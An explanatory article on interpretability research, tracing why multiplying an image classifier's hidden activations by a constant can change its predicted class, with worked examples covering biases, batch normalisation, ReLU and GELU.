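# How rescaling a network's hidden activations can change its classification

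## What is an activation direction, and why would its length not be expected to matter?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In between, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, which researchers can edit while the network runs. One of the simplest edits multiplies every number in such a list by the same positive constant. This keeps the proportions within the list the same, but it sometimes changes the label. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) reports an example in which the label for a photograph of a cougar changed to cheetah.

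The result matters for interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. Much of that work assumes that the meaning of a list of activations depends on its direction, which is set by the proportions among its numbers, and that its overall size shows only how strongly the meaning is present. Under that assumption, rescaling the activations should not have changed the network's classification of the cougar.

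### From pixels to a predicted class

A classifier computes in layers, and each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer before. Interpretability researchers have long studied the classifier InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), which won the classification task in a 2014 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It chooses among 1,000 classes. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) maps what its layers respond to. Early layers respond to textures and simple patterns, later ones to things like eyes, leaves and water, and those near the end to patterns that correspond closely to the classes.

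A layer consists of neurons, and a neuron is a small calculation that produces one number. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more constant, its bias, which is the same whatever the picture. Then it applies an activation function. In InceptionV1 this is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For a neuron with weights *w* and bias *b* that receives the list *x*, the output is

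ReLU(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *w* · *x* stands for the sum of the products. Take a neuron with weights 1 and −0.5 and a bias of −2. If it receives 3 and 4, the weighted sum is 3 − 2 = 1, the bias brings that down to −1, and ReLU returns 0. The neuron is off. With a bias of −0.5 it would have returned 0.5. So the bias sets a threshold that the weighted sum has to clear. Training fixes the weights and biases, and after that only the picture varies.

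A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it outputs for one image. InceptionV1 applies the same neurons to every patch of the image, so the vector has an entry for each kind of neuron at each position. The vector that enters the layer inception5a has 832 entries at each of 7 × 7 positions, or 40,768 in total.

The network ends with a list of scores called logits, one per class. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. A standard formula, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities without changing their order.

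### Direction and norm

An activation vector with only two numbers, say (3, 4), can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point 3 across and 4 up. The arrow's length, or norm, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing both numbers by 5 gives the vector's direction, (0.6, 0.8), which is an arrow of length 1 that points the same way. Multiplying the direction by the norm gives back the original vector, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The same arithmetic works for a vector with 40,768 numbers.

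Rescaling by α means multiplying an activation vector by a single positive number α and running the rest of the network with its weights and biases unchanged. With α = 2, the vector (3, 4) becomes (6, 8). Its norm doubles from 5 to 10, but its direction is still (0.6, 0.8). With α = 0.5, (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 2). The factor α must be positive because zero would erase the direction and a negative number would reverse it.

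### The view that features are directions

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network detects, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a wheel, though the term has proved hard to define precisely. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of InceptionV1, proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. The simplest case is a single neuron, whose direction lies along one axis of the layer's activation space.

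Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the idea into a formula. Each feature *i* has its own direction *W*ᵢ. When several features are present with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum

*x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

The features may be complicated functions of the picture, and only the step from their strengths to the activation vector has to be linear. The formula gives each feature its own strength, while the norm of the whole vector combines all the strengths into one number.

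Black and colleagues, who went on to criticise the view, summarise it fairly as the claim that direction encodes semantic content and magnitude "loosely encodes" intensity, uncertainty or strength of representation. Visualisation tools had treated direction and magnitude this way for years. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) drew a picture of what the network detected in each patch of an image, and sized the picture by the norm of the activation vector to show how strong the detection was. The activation atlases used an optimisation target that gave extra weight to the angle between two vectors.

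*Circuits Updates* (2024), from the same group at the AI company Anthropic, revised the wording of *Toy Models*. In it, Chris Olah wrote that the 2022 definition had combined two separate claims. The first is that every feature is a single line in activation space. The second, which Olah considered much deeper, is that features behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and become more intense when scaled. The second claim allows features that spread over several dimensions, such as a loop of points for the days of the week, where midnight on Tuesday might lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. Each point on the loop has its own ray, the set of all its positive multiples. Moving along a ray changes the feature's intensity, while changing its meaning requires a change of angle. Olah had little confidence that the definitions would last, and added that a bias can shift the zero point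 from which the rays start. This matters here because rescaling by α always scales a vector relative to the origin, so a rescaled vector can leave its ray if the rays start elsewhere.

Recent work keeps the central idea. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its running count of the characters in a line of text along a curve in a six-dimensional subspace of its activations. They read the model's estimate from the nearest point on the curve, and its confidence from the length of the vector within that subspace. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) still treats the linear storage of features as the most useful principle in the study of language models.

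### Why researchers came to hold it

The oldest evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Elhage and colleagues cite this result, but also cite work that disputes it. In vision, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear probes in 2016. A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores a network's activation vector for a concept by a weighted sum, so its weights are a direction. The probes were better at picking out cats or dogs in deeper layers.

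Single neurons turned out to be unreliable units of analysis. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things polysemantic. Combinations of neurons are often easier to interpret, and dimensionality reduction, which summarises many numbers with a few, is one way to find them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used matrix factorisation to sort thousands of activations into a handful of groups that a person could make sense of, although each image needed its own grouping.

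Superposition may explain the polysemantic neurons. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features with two numbers. When all five features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

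Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. A ReLU with a suitable bias can remove these false signals and keep the real one, as long as the false signals stay below a fixed threshold.

Elhage and colleagues also gave reasons to expect linear storage. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums. A neuron that matches a template gives a larger output when the match is better, so a feature's strength becomes length without any extra computation. If a feature has a direction, a neuron in the next layer can read it in one step. The researchers called it very unclear how much of their results on toy networks carries over to real ones.

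Much of this evidence gives good grounds for thinking that directions carry meaning, but weaker grounds for thinking that length doesn't matter. Probes and factorisations use activation vectors at the lengths ordinary inputs produce, so they hardly test whether a vector keeps its meaning when stretched well past its usual length.

### Stretching everything, or one feature

Researchers often stretch activations, but usually one feature at a time. Suppose that in the vector (3, 4) the first number represents fur and the second represents grass. Rescaling the vector by 2 gives (6, 8), which keeps fur and grass in the same proportion. Doubling only the fur gives (6, 4). The norm rises from 5 to about 7.2, but fur now outweighs grass, so the direction changes too. Anyone who thinks features are directions would expect this to change the output.

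Changing an activation vector along one direction can change a model's output. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a strength, plus a constant vector. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held its strength at ten times the highest value they had seen, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a model asked for the colour of grass answered "Green", but answered "Red" after the researchers suppressed one feature. Suppressing a second feature, which also responded to green things, did not change the answer.

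These experiments show that the direction of an activation vector affects behaviour, but not what effect its overall length has. Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate feature responded most strongly to the bridge itself and more weakly to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. They could not tell whether the strength of the response reflects confidence, whether the feature has central and marginal cases, or whether the autoencoder is imperfect.

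### Why the class should stay the same

Rescale the sum of features by α and the result is

α*x*₁*W*₁ + α*x*₂*W*₂ + …

Multiplying an activation by a positive number keeps the same features in the same proportions. If the activation's direction represents the content of the image, that content has not changed, so the ranking of the classes should stay the same. For example, an activation that represents a cougar should still represent a cougar when its length is doubled.

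Multiplying an activation vector by a positive number α provably cannot change the classification if every layer after the edited one takes only weighted sums, with no ReLU and no biases. Those layers are then equivalent to a single matrix *M*, a table of weights with one row per class, and the logits for an activation vector *a* are *Ma*. Since *M*(α*a*) = α(*Ma*), rescaling multiplies every logit by α, so the largest logit stays the largest.

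A made-up classifier has two classes, with weights (1, 0.5) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". The vector (3, 4) gives cat a logit of 3 + 2 = 5 and dog a logit of 4, so the prediction is cat, with a softmax probability of about 73%. Rescaling the vector by 2 gives logits of 10 and 8, and the prediction is still cat, at 88%. Rescaling it by 0.5 gives logits of 2.5 and 2, and the prediction is again cat, at 62%. In this example, as expected, changing the vector's length changes the confidence but not the prediction.

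Black and colleagues used the linear network as their point of comparison. The proof does not cover real classifiers, because their neurons switch on and off at thresholds and their biases are constants that α does not multiply. But we cannot tell from this how far a real activation vector has to stretch or shrink before the label changes, or whether the label would change at any length of practical interest.

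## What happened when researchers rescaled an image classifier's hidden activations?

Black and colleagues published a rescaling experiment on 23 September 2022 in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and later released the post as a paper. The research came from Conjecture, an AI safety company. Most of the paper sets out a new way of describing neural networks, which they called the polytope lens. The rescaling experiment takes up only a few paragraphs and plots, and they used it to argue that the view of features as directions is incomplete.

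### The network

Black and colleagues chose InceptionV1 because earlier interpretability research had treated it as "a kind of 'model system'", like fruit flies in genetics. They used the version that comes with PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks. They noted in a footnote that this version, unlike the original, has batch normalisation.

While a network trains, batch normalisation, or batch norm, takes each number inside a layer, subtracts its average over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. In a finished network, it normally uses an average and standard deviation stored from training, which don't depend on the incoming images. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet*, a convolution (a set of weighted sums repeated at every patch of the image) has no bias of its own, and batch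 norm and then ReLU follow it. Batch norm therefore supplies the constants that come from biases in the original network.

Batch normalisation does not undo a rescaling when it uses stored averages. If its inputs double, it still subtracts the same average and divides by the same standard deviation, so its outputs change. In training mode, it would cancel the rescaling of a whole batch by one factor, because the batch's average and standard deviation would be multiplied by that factor too. Black and colleagues do not say which mode they used, but stored averages are the usual choice for a trained network.

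The change of version also matters for comparisons with earlier work. In the original network, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. PyTorch's version has different weights, so its neurons may not match the original's one for one.

### The layer, the edit and the plots

The plots that name a layer use inception3a, the first of the network's nine inception blocks, each of which runs several convolutions side by side and joins their outputs. The vector that enters inception3a has 150,528 entries (192 at each of 28 × 28 positions), nearly four times as many as the vector that enters inception5a. Black and colleagues describe the features in such low layers as things like lines and curves, which do little to identify the class. So the direction they held fixed encoded something closer to a pattern of strokes and textures than to "cougar".

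For each plot, the researchers rescaled one image's activation vector by many values of α and recorded the logits each time. The plot shows one curve per class, with α on the horizontal axis and the logit on the vertical axis.

The predicted class at any α is the one with the highest curve. At α = 1 the activations are unchanged, so the highest curve there gives the network's ordinary prediction. The activation vector is longer than normal to the right of that point and shorter to the left. If, to use invented numbers, the cougar logit is 5 and the cheetah logit is 4 at α = 1, and they are 9 and 10 at α = 3, then the two curves must have crossed somewhere in between, where the prediction changed from cougar to cheetah. In a purely linear network the curves would be straight lines through zero, which never cross at a positive α.

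### The cougar and the other examples

In the best-known case, Black and colleagues scaled up the network's hidden activations for an image of a cougar, and the network then classified it as a cheetah. They say their plot shows that the meaning changed later in the network, although the direction in the scaled layer stayed the same. They do not name the layer they scaled in this example or give the scaling factor, α, at which the label changed.

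As α varies, the predicted class can change to a second class and then a third. Black and colleagues wrote that these neighbouring classes are "quite often (but not always) semantically related", and the only example they describe in words is the cougar, whose new class was cheetah. That would be surprising if the new class were random, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes include eight wild cats, so a class picked at random from the other 999 would be a wild cat less than 1% of the time. But the researchers chose which example to print, so we can't tell from it how often the new class is closely related.

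Two more plots show the logits for two images while α scales the activations at inception3a. On the same plots, Black and colleagues drew the density of the borders between linear regions, which are regions of activation space where the same later neurons are on. The density peaked at about half the vector's normal length. They also found "plenty of class changes" far from the origin, where borders were sparse. Stretching an activation vector can therefore change the label more than once, and the cougar was not the only case.

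At α = 0, the left end of such a plot, every photograph has the same all-zero activation vector, so the network gives every photograph the same logits and the same predicted class. Any image that the network normally puts in a different class must therefore change class somewhere between α = 0 and α = 1. This is true of nearly every image, whatever the network has learned, so it is more useful to look at how small α must be before the class changes. Nothing comparable forces a change when α rises above 1, which makes the cougar a more informative example than an image whose label changes as α shrinks to zero.

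Changing the direction of the activations at the same layer also changes the class. In a separate experiment, Black and colleagues moved from the inception3a activations of one image to those of an image from another class, using spherical interpolation, which gradually rotates one vector toward the other. The path passed through several other classes. So at inception3a the predicted class depends on both the direction and the length of the activation vector.

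### Random noise and an untrained network

Black and colleagues repeated the rescaling under two other conditions. In one, they scaled Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) instead of the activations from a photograph. The density of region borders again peaked between the vector and the origin. They concluded that the peak does not depend on a real image, and that a dense shell of borders seemed to surround the origin in every direction they looked. They do not discuss what happened to the predicted class in this test.

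The activations that enter inception3a have passed through a ReLU, so none is negative, whereas about half of the numbers in ordinary Gaussian noise are. A noise vector therefore points in a direction that no photograph could produce. Noise is a reasonable way to check the network's geometry, but a poor guide to how often a real image changes class.

In the other condition, Black and colleagues scaled activations in an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. The predicted class never changed, and the peak in border density was missing. They attributed the constant class to something resembling rank collapse, in which different inputs produce more and more similar activations as they pass through the layers. In their untrained network, different images ended up with the same output. They suspected a quirk of their version of InceptionV1, perhaps its batch norm, but said they had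 not investigated. They did not conclude from the result that a network becomes sensitive to scale only through training.

One possible cause is PyTorch's default initialization, which draws an untrained copy's weights at random around zero with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A neuron that adds up 832 inputs with weights that small typically produces a number less than a third the size of its inputs, so the signal from the image would shrink at block after block. Batch norm would not restore it if it used its initial stored mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, which leave the numbers unchanged. By the last layer almost nothing of the image would remain, and the logits would consist almost entirely of that layer's biases. The class with the largest bias would then win for every image at any ordinary α.

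Black and colleagues do not say whether they used these starting values, so this explanation is a guess, though it fits their report that different images led to the same output. Whatever the cause, the control is a weak test of scale sensitivity, because a network that gives the same answer for every image will also give that answer when someone rescales one image's activations. An untrained network whose output still depends on the image would be a better comparison.

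### What the experiment left unmeasured

The published examples from the trained network come from at most three photographs, the cougar and the two images at inception3a. Black and colleagues don't report a flip rate, the share of test images whose class changes at a given α. A flip rate of 5% at α = 2 would have very different consequences for interpretability than one of 80%, and the cougar example is compatible with either.

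They also did not count how often the new class was related to the old one. Such a count would need a rule for which classes are related and a comparison with the number of related pairs expected by chance. ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds, for instance, so a change from one breed to another would be weaker evidence than a change from cougar to cheetah.

Black and colleagues also did not compare layers. The choice of layer could matter a lot, because activations rescaled at inception3a pass through all nine inception blocks, while those rescaled just before the final layer pass through only one set of weighted sums and biases. Elsewhere in the paper, when they studied how the density of region borders varies between images, they averaged over 200 interpolations and repeated the measurement at several layers. They did not do the same for the class changes under rescaling, and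 they tested only one type of image classifier.

The most important gap is that Black and colleagues did not report the range of norms that real images produce at inception3a, or where the class changes fell in relation to it. Photographs naturally produce activation vectors of different lengths, so some rescaled vectors are still within the normal range. If the longest vectors at a layer are about twice as long as typical ones, a class change at α = 1.5 happens at an ordinary length. A change at α = 20 happens in a part of activation space that no photograph reaches, where there is no reason to expect the network to classify sensibly. The paper also has no link to code that would let someone else check where the changes fell.

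### What Black and colleagues concluded

The researchers' main conclusion was that, in a network with nonlinearities, scaling one layer's activations can change the direction of the activation vector in later layers, even though the direction in the scaled layer stays the same. They explained this by later neurons switching on or off as the activations grow or shrink.

The researchers thought this was a problem for what they called the naive version of the features-as-directions view, which holds that rescaling should change only intensity. They wrote that the view needs something like a "distribution of validity" to accommodate the experiment, meaning a range of activations within which a direction represents the right feature and outside which it doesn't. The view doesn't specify this range, and they wanted to find it because a model might behave unpredictably beyond it.

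Black and colleagues did not think the experiment was a reason to abandon the view that features are directions. They counted the related classes in its favour, since an image reclassified from cougar to cheetah is "still a big cat". They also cited work by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, who reverse-engineered the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 and rebuilt them by hand. The network's performance barely dropped when it used the handmade versions. Black and colleagues took this as a sign that the view captures a substantial part of how networks work.

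The researchers therefore asked for an account of invariances, meaning a way to identify parts of a network's representation that keep a single meaning under changes such as scaling, and for a clearer way to tell when activations have left the range in which directions can be trusted. They proposed linear regions as the tool for both, but judged that the evidence only partially supported their prediction about the second. They were not sure whether the gains were worth the extra complexity.

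Some people objected that the experiment was unfair because nobody should expect a network's meanings to survive so far outside their usual range. Black and colleagues agreed that such a range exists and replied that it was a central reason for proposing the polytope lens. They criticized the features-as-directions view, which assumes that representations are linear, for treating a direction as valid at every length.

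## Why does rescaling change the predicted class?

Rescaling can change the predicted class because layers add constants regardless of their input, namely the biases and the shifts inside batch normalisation. A ReLU network without these constants gives the same class at every α, while a network with them can change its class even if it contains no nonlinearity. Black and colleagues attribute the class changes to nonlinearity, which lets later neurons switch on or off. Later neurons do switch, but a ReLU alone doesn't make them do so.

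### Operations that preserve the class

A function *f* is positively homogeneous if multiplying its input by any positive number α also multiplies its output by α, that is, *f*(α*x*) = α*f*(*x*). ReLU has this property because it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplying by α doesn't change a number's sign. For example, doubling the input from 3 to 6 doubles the output from 3 to 6, while doubling it from −3 to −6 leaves the output at zero.

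Most other operations in an image classifier are positively homogeneous too. A convolution without a bias computes weighted sums, average pooling takes the mean of a patch, and max pooling takes its largest value, so multiplying the input by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor. Joining the outputs of parallel branches, as an inception block does, preserves this property. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) includes skip connections as well. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so if the block *G* is homogeneous, then α*x* + *G*(α*x*) = α(*x* + *G*(*x*)).

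A chain of homogeneous operations is itself homogeneous. Rescaling a hidden layer by a positive factor α therefore multiplies the output of every later layer, including the logits, by α. No neuron switches on or off, and the predicted class stays the same because all the logits scale by the same factor.

This also holds for nonlinear networks. A linear function must be homogeneous and also additive, meaning that its output for the sum of two inputs is the sum of its outputs for each. ReLU is not additive, since ReLU(3) + ReLU(−3) is 3 while ReLU(3 − 3) is 0. So a deep ReLU network without biases can compute complicated nonlinear functions of an image, yet its predicted class does not depend on the length of its activation vectors.

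### Biases and batch normalisation

Rescaling a layer's activations rescales the weighted inputs to the next layer but not the bias added to them. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) illustrate this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* with the function *F*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*. Multiplying its output by zero gives zero, but multiplying its input by zero gives *b*.

Suppose a layer's activations are multiplied by a positive factor α. A neuron in the next layer, with weighted sum *s* and bias *b* before rescaling, then computes α*s* + *b* and is on when that number is positive. If *s* and *b* have the same sign, changing α never switches the neuron. If they have opposite signs, the neuron switches when α passes −*b*/*s*, turning on if *s* is positive and off if *s* is negative. Each neuron in this layer switches at most once as α grows. Neurons in deeper layers can switch several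 times, because their inputs no longer grow in proportion to α.

In PyTorch's InceptionV1, most of these constants come from batch normalisation. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, the paper that introduced the method, reduce it in a finished network to one multiplication and one addition:

*y* = (γ/*S*) · *x* + (β − γ*E*/*S*).

Here *E* and *S* are the average and standard deviation stored from training (*S* includes a tiny number that prevents division by zero), and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. All four are fixed after training, so the second bracket acts as a bias. Ioffe and Szegedy leave the ordinary bias out of the preceding layer because subtracting the average would cancel it, and β serves the same purpose.

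If *E* = 5, *S* = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula becomes *y* = 0.5*x* − 2. An input of 5 gives 0.5 and an input of 10 gives 3, so doubling the input multiplies the output by six. The ReLU that follows is on only if *x* is above 4, so shrinking the input of 5 by more than a fifth turns the neuron off.

The threshold of 4 is close to the average input of 5. Batch normalisation tends to produce this result because it subtracts the average from each input, so unless β is large, the threshold lies among the values that ordinary images produce. Modest changes in α could then switch many neurons on or off. But where *E* and β are both near zero, the threshold is also near zero, and rescaling has little effect.

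### Rescaling is the same as shrinking the biases

The effect of rescaling has an exact formula. Let *F*(*h*; *b*) stand for the logits that the rest of the network computes from the activation vector *h*. The letter *b* stands for all the biases in the later layers, including the constants from batch normalisation. The first of these layers has weights *W*₁ and biases *b*₁. When it receives α*h* instead of *h*, it computes

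ReLU(*W*₁α*h* + *b*₁) = ReLU(α(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁/α)) = α · ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁/α).

The first step factors α out of the bracket, which divides the bias by α. The second step uses the homogeneity of ReLU. The result is α times what the layer would output for the original *h* with biases *b*₁/α.

The second later layer thus receives a vector with the same factor α in front, and the same two steps apply to its own weights and biases. The factor moves down the network one layer at a time until it reaches the logits:

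*F*(α*h*; *b*) = α · *F*(*h*; *b*/α).

The α in front multiplies all the logits equally, so it doesn't affect which is highest. Rescaling an activation vector by α therefore has the same effect on the predicted class as dividing every later bias by α.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give an equivalent formula for a whole ReLU network and use it to show that multiplying all of a network's biases by one constant doesn't change how many linear regions it has. Their main results are for networks without the shared weights of a convolution, and they say they had not checked the details for convolutional and residual networks. The formula requires only homogeneity, so it also holds for networks with convolutions, pooling and skip connections.

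Rescaling an activation vector by α has the same effect, apart from an overall factor, as dividing the biases of every later layer by α. Multiplying the later weights by α has a different effect, because the divisor grows with each layer. Hanin and Rolnick show that multiplying all the weights by a constant *c* is equivalent, apart from an overall factor, to dividing the biases of the first layer by *c*, those of the second by *c*², and so on.

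Readers can check the identity in PyTorch's InceptionV1 by modifying the layers after the chosen point. In every batch normalisation layer, they would divide the stored average *E* and the shift β by α and leave *S* and γ unchanged. They would also divide the final layer's biases by α. Given the original activation vector, the modified network should predict the same class as the original network does for the rescaled vector.

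### Very long and very short vectors

As α grows, *b*/α shrinks towards zero, and the predicted class becomes the one that *F*(*h*; 0) gives, which is the class the network would predict without its biases. A ReLU network's logits, plotted against α, consist of finitely many straight pieces, so the class stops changing after some finite α.

The bias-free network in this limit is the trained network with its biases removed. It may classify badly because its weights were trained with the biases present. Networks trained without biases from the start can classify well, but they have different weights. Scaling up the cougar's activation vector far enough makes the label settle on whatever the bias-free network predicts, which need not be a big cat.

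As α shrinks to zero, *b*/α grows without limit, so the constants outweigh the image's contribution. The logits approach *F*(0; *b*), which is the same for every photograph. Since the logits change continuously with α, each photograph also gets the class of the all-zero vector over some range of small positive α, and the width of that range varies between photographs.

The results for both limits require that a single class has the highest logit. If two classes tie for the highest logit in the limit, the identity doesn't determine which of them the network predicts as the scaling factor approaches that limit.

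### A small network that turns a cougar into a cheetah

A made-up network with two neurons shows all of this in numbers. The activation vector is *h* = (2, 1), and the rest of the network computes

*u* = ReLU(*h*₁)
*v* = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 4)
cougar logit = *u*
cheetah logit = 0.5*u* + 2*v*.

Rescaling *h* by α gives (2α, α), so *u* = 2α and *v* = ReLU(3α − 4). The bias of −4 in neuron *v* is the only term that does not scale with α.

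| α | *u* | *v* | Cougar logit | Cheetah logit | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | cougar |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | cougar |
| 4/3 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 1.33 | cougar |
| 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | tie |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | cheetah |
| 10 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 62 | cheetah |

Neuron *v* is off until α reaches 4/3. Above that, the cheetah logit is α + 2(3α − 4) = 7α − 8, which grows faster than the cougar logit, 2α. The two are equal when 5α = 8, so the predicted class changes from cougar to cheetah at α = 1.6.

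The direction of *h* is the same in every row, but the direction of (*u*, *v*) changes from (1, 0) at α = 1 to about (0.89, 0.45) at α = 2. Black and colleagues described this change of direction in later layers.

We can check the identity at α = 2 by leaving *h* at (2, 1) and halving the bias to −2. Then *u* = 2 and *v* = ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, so the logits are 2 and 3. Doubling them gives 4 and 6, as in the table.

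If the bias is removed completely, *v* = 3α, and the logits are 2α for cougar and 7α for cheetah. The network then predicts cheetah at every α, including α = 1. This matches the original network's prediction at large α, as the identity implies. Removing the bias makes the prediction stable but also changes it, so a scale-invariant prediction is not necessarily correct.

If we instead keep the bias and remove the ReLUs, *u* stays the same and *v* = 3α − 4 even when that is negative. The cheetah logit is then 7α − 8 for all α, which is below 2α when α < 1.6 and above it when α > 1.6. The class is therefore the same as in the original network at every α, so the bias accounts for the whole flip in this example.

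### A flip with no nonlinearity

A simpler case has no hidden neurons. Let the activation vector be (3, 1). The cat logit is the first number, and the dog logit is the second number plus a bias of 3. Multiplying the vector by α gives a cat logit of 3α and a dog logit of α + 3. At α = 1 these are 3 and 4, so the prediction is dog. Both are 4.5 at α = 1.5, and the prediction is cat for any larger α.

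In this example, the dog's bias of 3 determines the predicted class when α is small. At large α the bias has little effect, so the larger number in the activation vector determines the class.

The final layer of a typical classifier is affine, meaning that it computes a linear function plus a constant. It takes weighted sums of the last activation vector and adds a bias for each class, with no ReLU. Rescaling that vector changes the weighted sums but not the biases, so it can change the predicted class without any neuron switching on or off. Black and colleagues claim that a fully linear network keeps its class under rescaling. This is correct if "linear" excludes constants, but many people also call affine layers linear, and the claim fails for those.

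ReLUs allow more complicated changes in the predicted class. In an affine network, each logit plotted against α is a straight line. Two lines cross at most once, so a class that loses the lead to another never regains it. In a network with both biases and ReLUs, the lines bend each time a neuron switches on or off, so a class can lose the lead and later regain it.

### GELU and other smooth activation functions

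ReLU is one of a small family of homogeneous activation functions. Bamberger, Heckel and Krahmer (2023), in *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks*, prove that a continuous activation function keeps every bias-free network positively homogeneous only if its graph consists of two straight pieces that meet at the origin. This condition rules out curved functions but allows ReLU and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

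The best-known curved activation function is GELU, which many transformers use. It multiplies a number *z* by Φ(*z*), the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve is below *z*. GELU turns 1 into about 0.84 and 2 into about 1.95, so doubling the input more than doubles the output. Above about 3, GELU returns almost exactly its input, as ReLU does, so doubling the input roughly doubles the output.

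The derivation of the bias identity also works for GELU, except that factoring α out of the activation function changes the function from *z*Φ(*z*) to *z*Φ(α*z*). Rescaling an activation vector by α therefore has the same effect on the class as dividing every later bias by α and replacing every later GELU with *z*Φ(α*z*). This function is close to ReLU when α is large. When α is small, Φ(α*z*) is close to one half, so the function is close to the linear function *z*/2. A GELU network without biases thus behaves like a ReLU network when α is large and like a linear network when α is small, and the two may predict different classes.

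Rescaling can change the predicted class even in a network with one input and no biases. Let *h* = 1 be a hidden activation that is multiplied by α, and let *p* = GELU(α*h*) and *q* = GELU(−α*h*). The cougar logit is *p*, and the cheetah logit is 0.5*p* − *q*. At α = 1 the logits are about 0.84 and 0.58, so the network predicts cougar. At α = 0.25 they are about 0.15 and 0.175, so it predicts cheetah. The prediction changes at about α = 0.43. With ReLU in place of GELU, *q* would be zero and the network would predict cougar at every positive α.

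For networks with smooth activation functions, Black and colleagues were right to attribute the change in predicted class to nonlinearity, although biases also contribute. How much each contributes depends on the size of the inputs to the activation functions. If most inputs are far from zero, GELU acts like ReLU and the biases cause most of the change.

### Trained networks without biases

If biases cause scale sensitivity in ReLU networks, one remedy is to train networks without them. Hesse and colleagues did this on ImageNet with three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and a variant of ResNet-50. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring ones, fell from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16, and from 92.56% to 91.12% for the ResNet-50 variant. The researchers were surprised that the loss was so small. They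 guessed, but did not test, that a network without biases learns some kind of averaging across a layer that makes up for them.

Hesse and colleagues were mainly interested in attribution, or working out how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. Integrated Gradients, a respected attribution method, usually needs between 20 and 300 passes through the network. In a positively homogeneous network, a formula gives the same answer in one pass. Hesse and colleagues also multiplied test images by numbers below 1, which lowers their contrast. This sharply reduced the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet but did not change that of the bias-free version.

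Geng and colleagues ran a larger version of this test. They trained networks with and without biases on four image collections and then multiplied the test images by constants from 1 down to 0.0001. On ImageNet they used ResNet50 and averaged the accuracy over three runs:

| Multiplier | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.37% | 73.82% |
| 0.25 | 66.72% | 73.82% |
| 0.1 | 47.27% | 73.82% |
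| 0.05 | 21.81% | 73.82% |
| 0.01 | 0.21% | 73.82% |
| 0.001 | 0.10% | 73.82% |

The constant column follows from the mathematics, so it only confirms that the code was correct. The other column shows how much biases matter in a trained network. Accuracy fell by 28.1 percentage points between multipliers of 1 and 0.1, so the predicted class must have changed for at least 28.1% of the images. The true share is probably higher, because a misclassified image can move to another wrong class without affecting accuracy.

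The last row fits the limit for small α. ImageNet's validation set has the same number of images in each of 1,000 classes, so a network that gives every image the same label is right exactly 0.1% of the time. Geng and colleagues also gave several well-known classifiers an all-zero image. Networks with biases favoured particular classes, and a vision transformer did so strongly. A network without biases has logits of zero for this image, so it rates all classes as equally likely.

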